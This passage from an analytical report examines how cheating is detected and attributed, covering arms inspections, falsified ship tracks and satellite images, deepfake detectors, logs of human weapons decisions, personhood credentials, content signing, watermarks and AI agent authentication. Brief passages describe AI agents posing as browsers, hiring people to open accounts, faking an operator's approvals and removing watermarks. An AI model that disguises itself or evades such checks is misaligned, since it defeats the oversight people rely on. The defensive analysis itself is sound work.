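so the inspectors have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that they recognise a violation when they visit it. The table shows how the chance changes if the cheat builds dummy sites, which look suspicious but contain nothing, or disguises the violations so well that inspectors notice only one in ten of those they visit.

| Situation | Sites | Visits | Chance of finding a violation |
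|---|---|---|---|
| Five violations, no deception | 100 | 20 | 68% |
| One violation, no deception | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Five violations and 100 dummy sites | 200 | 20 | 41% |
| The same, with more visits | 200 | 40 | 68% |
| Five well-disguised violations | 100 | 100 | 41% |

Dummy sites only add work for inspectors. If dummies double the number of sites, making twice as many visits restores the original chance of finding a violation. Disguising the real site is a much worse problem, because inspectors would probably find nothing even if they visited every site. Verification therefore depends less on how many fakes a cheat can produce than on whether a fake can fool inspectors during a visit.

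An inspector on site is much harder to fool than a satellite. A satellite sees a site from above, often at times the cheat can predict, so the cheat needs to fake only that view. An inspector can walk round a missile, measure it, read its serial number, hold a radiation detector against it and ask to see the next room. A decoy that passed all these checks would need nearly everything the real weapon has. Most cheats also want to hide something real, which could mean making a weapons plant look like a tyre factory to people standing inside it.

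Hosts can still deceive visitors if they control the visit. In June 1944 a Red Cross delegate toured the Theresienstadt ghetto, in German-occupied Czechoslovakia, along a route the SS had chosen. The month before, the SS had deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. It had also smartened up the streets and made prisoners rehearse scenes of ordinary life. The delegate wrote a favourable report. New START made this kind of staging difficult because inspectors named the site they wanted only after they had landed, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there.

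Random visits also miss any site that is not on the list. Finding such sites depends on satellites, informants and, increasingly, public data, which a cheating party can try to falsify.

### False ship positions and altered pictures

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and tracking websites publish the signals. In June 2021 these sites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa, in Ukraine, to within a few kilometres of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. No one has publicly established who created the false tracks. Smugglers carrying oil to North Korea in breach of United Nations sanctions have also broadcast false positions and the identities of other ships.

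A radar satellite can detect a ship's hull whatever the ship broadcasts, even through cloud. False tracks mostly add work for a government with such satellites, and a ship whose broadcast position doesn't match its radar position draws attention. Port officials or insurers who have only the broadcasts are much easier to deceive.

It matters who took a satellite picture. A government that runs its own satellites receives the images directly, so an adversary would have to break into its systems to change them. Publishing a false image or calling a real one false is easier. In July 2014, after a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry released satellite pictures that seemed to implicate Ukrainian forces. Two years later, arms control researchers in California concluded that the pictures had been altered. A country that catches another breaking a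 treaty usually wants its allies to act on the evidence, and doubts about the pictures make it harder to persuade them, even when the country's own analysts have no doubts.

Software that detects fakes is least reliable for the pictures needed for arms control, such as those of silos, launchers and craters, which often have nobody in them. In June 2025 an AI-manipulated video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran spread widely. Israel did strike the prison that month, which probably made the video easier to believe. According to *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026), several forensic teams found that many of the most advanced detectors depended on people being in the scene. Detectors mostly learned to recognise false faces, from clues such as odd blinking or skin texture. The teams found the same limitation with a suspected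 fake explosion on a Tehran street and with suspected fake protest footage from Georgia.

Specialised software may detect fakes better than general detectors. Sarah Barrington and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that strong general detectors struggled to tell real explosion videos from generated ones. Accuracy could improve greatly when they combined software trained only on explosions with a model of the physics. As anlen and Wojciak note, nobody can build a separate detector for every kind of scene. But an arms control agency deals mostly with a few kinds, such as missile bases and test sites, and has many genuine pictures of them to train on. Small changes to a genuine image would probably still be the hardest to detect. An early method for detecting fabricated satellite images looked for large changes in the landscape, so it could miss a single erased launcher.

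### Proving that a person decided

Arms treaties have mainly set limits on objects. Some proposed agreements would instead require a person to make a decision, such as choosing a target, which a satellite cannot photograph. In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed that armed forces record each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and what command the operator gave. The armed forces would keep the record secret but give an international body its hash, a short code computed from the record. Changing any detail of the record would change the code. If someone later alleged that a machine had attacked by itself, the government could hand over the record, and the body could use the hash to confirm that it had not been altered.

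The hash would show that nobody had changed the record since the government submitted the hash. It could not show that the original record was true, because software can log commands as an operator's when no operator is there. It also could not show that a real operator had thought about the decision, or that the government had logged the attacks made by all its weapons.

Logs are better at exposing careless governments than dishonest ones. If a log showed that one operator approved 1,200 targets in an hour, one every three seconds, it would be strong evidence that nobody was really choosing. A dishonest government could have software approve targets at a believable pace, much as Westwood's survey program paused to imitate a person reading the questions.

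Suppose a government that keeps people in control produces a convincing log 95 percent of the time, while one that lets its machines run without human control and doesn't disguise it does so 10 percent of the time. An inspector who thought the two cases equally likely should be about 90 percent sure of human control after seeing a convincing log. But if the second government can simulate an operator well enough to produce a convincing log 90 percent of the time, the same evidence should make the inspector only about 51 percent sure.

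Physical tests would help a little. An inspector could pick a drone at random, cut its radio link and see whether it still attacked a target on a test range. But its owner could install different software before the test and change it back afterwards. Owners have a strong incentive to do this, because jamming disables drones that need an operator, while those that choose their own targets can keep operating.

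Governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear launches. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 American and Chinese experts proposed building on that principle with safeguards for military AI, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) described reported talks in November on a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

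The declaration that the three countries' leaders issued in Shenzhen on 19 November was much vaguer. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists agreement on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the principle that nobody should fight a nuclear war, but no promise about AI. The leaders also pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In early December, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep theirs under human control, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so they could not set an example by opening their own command systems to inspection.

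Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have made no formal commitments. A promise that outsiders cannot check may still hold if nobody wants to break it, and few leaders would want to let a machine make the decision to launch. Nuclear forces also have some physical safeguards. In American missile launch centres, two officers have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. A motor could turn a key instead, but an inspector could find a motor more easily than a change in software.

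Verifying what the person who gave the order relied on would be much harder. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One safeguard might require two warning systems that share no software to both detect an attack before officers advise a launch. Inspectors could hardly check this without seeing some of a country's most secret equipment. Without such a safeguard, a president could order a launch because AI software had wrongly reported incoming missiles and still keep the promise of human launch authority. An accurate log would show that a human made the decision.

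## Which measures could restore attribution, and what would they cost?

An arms inspector can read the number on a missile and look it up in a declaration. Most online accounts, recordings and AI agents have no comparable identifier. Engineers have proposed ways to add one, and legislators have started to require people to disclose their use of AI.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

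A swarm is cheap because one operator can open any number of accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that a person can get only once from each issuer. A tax office, for example, could check that an applicant has a tax number and has not enrolled before, then put the credential on their phone. When the holder joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also creates a pseudonym that stays the same on that forum and differs everywhere else. The forum can limit each person to one account and keep out people it has banned without learning their names, and the issuer can't see where they use the credential.

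The scheme relies on AI's inability, as of 2024, to appear in person or forge well-made digital signatures, so it doesn't matter how well a program can chat. But the credential only restores the ability to count people. It is weak evidence that the holder wrote a given post, because the holder can let an AI agent write every post.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, enrols people with a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises, confirms that they are new to the system and issues a World ID. By the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

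Since October, businesses have been able to use World ID in Zoom video meetings. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the software compares the picture taken by the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the call, and shows a "Human" badge if all three match. The check is meant to prevent frauds like the one in 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. The badge stays active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Unless the software checks again during that time, someone could pass with their own face and use a deepfake of another person on the next call.

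An operator who needs a thousand verified accounts has to find a thousand people, but paying them may not cost much. World credentials were on sale for as little as $30 in 2023, and the project acknowledged the problem, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which draws on evidence from an online marketplace, describes a scenario where an automated buyer pays workers $12 to $15 for each account they open. At these prices, a thousand accounts would cost between $12,000 and $30,000, which might deter a prankster but not a government.

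The best evidence about renting comes from Idena, a blockchain network that began in 2019 and paid its verified members a small income. Every one to three weeks, members had to solve puzzles during the same two minutes, so that one person could not verify several accounts. Idena also locked up part of each account's earnings. Someone who sold an account could still withdraw this money, and doing so cancelled the account's verified status, which made buying accounts risky. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that operators rented people instead. They paid members to keep solving the puzzles, took their secret keys and ran the accounts themselves. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40 percent of all accounts. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and the finding is more credible because it reflects badly on his own project.

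Idena paid people to join, so renting may be rarer where a credential earns nothing, though an influence campaign could still pay members for their accounts. Frequent checks work better against theft than against renting, because members will take the checks for someone renting their account but not for a thief. Platforms would therefore still have to look for coordinated behaviour among verified accounts.

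Governments already keep lists with one entry per person. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds state-issued identity data. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that in early 2026 no wallet was in use or had a security certificate.

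The wallets do not yet offer an anonymous way to prove personhood to any website. A site that asked a wallet directly would have to register with the authorities, and it could recognise the same person's data elsewhere. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a single registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer checks the wallet and signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The browser then spends one token at each site. If a site accepts three issuers and each gives a person 20 tokens a month, one person can pass as at most 60 visitors a month. This limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has one pseudonym at each issuer. It doesn't work yet because current wallet designs let people delete a pseudonym and get another.

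### Signed records and watermarks

The main standard for signing pictures, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the format. A camera or editing program writes a list of statements about a file, such as which device made it and whether AI altered it. It ties the list to the file and signs it with a secret key, so anyone can check it against a public certificate. Leica released the first consumer camera to do this in October 2023. Adobe's software and some image generators also attach these records.

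A valid signature is good evidence of which device or program produced a file, but it cannot show that the scene was real. A camera would validly sign a photograph of an inflatable howitzer. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard also allows an "exclusion range", parts of the file that someone can change without the check detecting it. Signing can also fail inside the camera. Nikon suspended its signing service in September 2025 after a photographer found a way to make one of its models sign an image it had not taken.

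Losing the record is much easier than forging one. A screenshot doesn't carry over the original's record, and most ways of uploading a file remove it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that anyone can paste the standard's logo onto a picture that has no record. There is little evidence on how often records survive reposting. In October 2025 the Washington Post put an AI-generated video with such a record on eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. A test with one video can't give a rate, but it shows that large platforms were not reliably passing the information on. A 2025 California law is due to bar large platforms from knowingly stripping these records starting in January 2027.

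Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the content. One method for text uses a secret key to sort the words a model could write next into two halves, and makes the model slightly favour one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, give or take 7, so 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Image generators add watermarks through small changes to pixels, which can survive compression and resizing. But paraphrasing text with a second model can remove its watermark, and people who run a downloaded model can delete the code that adds one.

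Someone can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated, which would help a politician who wants to disown it. A watermark is safer when used to look up a picture's record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using it to find a stored copy of the signed record when a picture has lost its own. If the picture doesn't match the stored record, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate.

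### Whose agent, and whose call?

Websites have usually relied on visiting programs to name themselves, and any program can give a false name. Web Bot Auth, a standard still in development, adds a signature. An operator publishes a public key, its agent signs each request with the matching secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, accepts signed agents through its own programme. The signature identifies whoever holds the key, but it doesn't show that an AI model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same key.

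Tracing an agent to a person or company that a court can reach takes a further step. Under the scheme in *MAGIQ* (2026), a user names the agent and the device it runs on, creates keys for it and signs them. The provider checks the signatures and records which user the agent belongs to. Other proposals use "agent cards", files that list an agent's name, skills and address. The agent's publisher writes the card and can sign it.

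*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of 30 agents published a stable name and a range of internet addresses that a website could check. Six used names resembling that of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like people. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Websites can't turn away every machine, because automated visits made up more than 53 percent of web traffic in 2025, according to Porcelli. They could admit machines with signatures and people with tokens, and refuse the rest.

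Signatures would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because an intruder has no reason to sign its requests. Investigators would still need the supplier's logs, and planted canaries might help.

A telephone company can sign a number that the caller has no right to use. American companies have signed caller numbers since 2021, rating how far they vouch for each one. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls of January 2024, gave them the highest rating although the number belonged to someone else. It paid $1 million to settle the case. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying callers such as bank staff, lists other ways verification can fail. A caller may present someone else's genuine credential, or one that the bank has revoked. Under the proposal, if the recipient's phone can't check whether a credential is still valid, it would display that uncertainty instead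 of guessing.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | What it requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots and voice agents | Providers make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, generators | Providers mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
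| EU AI Act, deepfakes | Whoever uses the system discloses deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | 2 August 2026 |
| California's bot law | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | July 2019 |
| Utah's AI law | Businesses admit to using AI when a customer clearly asks | May 2024 |
| US Federal Communications Commission ruling | Callers generally need consent before using an AI-generated voice | February 2024 |

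Fines for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A voluntary code asks providers to use several layers of marking, so that if one is lost, another may survive. The rules exempt routine corrections of spelling and grammar, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. The marking duty has covered older generators for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the rules to help with transparency and accountability, but doesn't expect them to deal with threats such as foreign interference on their own.

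American enforcement is patchy. California's bot law has produced few if any prominent cases. The Federal Communications Commission treats an AI-generated voice as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so people who receive such a call without consenting can sue for $500 or more. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of that law. The commission fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million for disguising the caller's number, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges.

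Most people who clone a voice to defraud or impersonate someone are already breaking the law, and another offence will hardly deter them. Disclosure rules may have more effect through the companies that supply the tools. If a popular generator marks everything it produces by default, the marks will stay on the work of deceivers who are too careless to remove them. Prosecutors may also find it easier to prove that someone hid their use of a bot than to prove fraud.

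### Why an unmarked item proves so little

Honest users have the most to gain from marks that show whether something is genuine or machine-made. A news agency wants readers to know that its photographs are genuine, and a clinic loses little by telling callers that they are talking to a machine. A forger has no reason to label a forgery, because the label would defeat its purpose.

Suppose 90 percent of all AI-made videos carry a watermark, but only 5 percent of those meant to deceive. If a viewer thinks a video is equally likely to be genuine or deceptive, finding no watermark raises the chance that it is genuine only from 50 to 51 percent.

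Signing genuine videos could be more useful, but only if nearly all of them were signed. The table assumes that the viewer again starts at even odds and that deceptive videos never carry a valid camera signature.

| Genuine videos that still have a signature when people see them | Chance that an unsigned video is genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If 90 percent of genuine videos started out signed and platforms removed half of the signatures, the chance would be 35 percent. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly argues that a missing record becomes a reason for suspicion only if people attach records to everything, synthetic or not. That would require stable, widespread infrastructure, which the internet doesn't have.

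Adler and colleagues expect people to start suspecting unverified AI agents, because owners with nothing to hide will verify theirs. Owners who are only slightly less trustworthy will then verify theirs too. Economists call this process unravelling. It works if honest people can disclose easily and have no other reason to keep quiet, but some have other reasons.

### Who would pay for it

If 90 percent of genuine videos were signed, viewers would believe very few unsigned videos, including the genuine ones. Some of these would come from old phones, and others from people who are afraid that a signature could lead the police to them. A protester who films a beating might have to risk being identified in order to be believed. This harm would grow as signing became more useful to everyone else.

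Personhood credentials could suppress speech even if the cryptography works perfectly. Adler and colleagues warn that people may speak less freely if they merely fear that someone could link their posts to their names, and that readers may discount anyone who has no credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. Governments could also exclude people unintentionally, since about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential.

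Less private systems are easier to build. In July 2025, China introduced an officially voluntary national service that lets people prove their legal identity to websites through the state. Porcelli reports that in the American states that require age checks, one company serves more than 60 percent of the websites that carry them out, and it often asks visitors for a photograph of their face or identity document. Adler and colleagues argue for personhood credentials partly because institutions overwhelmed by bots may otherwise turn to systems that record everyone's identity.

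Payment can also distort consent. Torpey reports that in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there because the company had used cryptocurrency to induce people to take part. That October, the Philippine privacy regulator cited similar grounds when it ordered World to stop operating. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores an alternative called pseudonym parties, where people gather in person at the same time and each leaves with one anonymous token. No one has to show a document or have their eyes scanned, but dissidents might not want to be seen there.

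Whoever issues credentials gains power over the people who need them. Under Porcelli's scheme, a state that ran the issuer could learn who holds tokens and how often they collect new ones, though not which sites they visit. It could also cut off a person's supply of tokens by cancelling their identity data. Competing issuers reduce that power, but each additional issuer lets every person hold more accounts. If a forum accepted ten issuers, an operator could get ten accounts for each person they hired.

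An issuer can also give credentials to people who don't exist. Porcelli notes that if an issuer signs tokens without checking anyone, every site that trusts it will admit machines until someone removes it from the list of trusted issuers. A government that runs influence campaigns would therefore be a poor issuer for the platforms it targets. An American platform that accepted credentials from the Russian state would let Russian operators have as many verified accounts as they liked, but if it refused them, it would treat millions of ordinary Russians as possible bots.

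Democracies also have reasons to leave their own operations unmarked. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had used at least 300 fake Twitter accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. Undercover officers carry genuine documents in false names, and an agency could presumably get a genuine credential for a false online identity in the same way. A government can still sign its true statements, as it authenticates hotline messages, and leave its deceptions unsigned. Foreign officials could then trust that a signed speech came from the government, but they could not tell from a missing signature who had made an anonymous recording.
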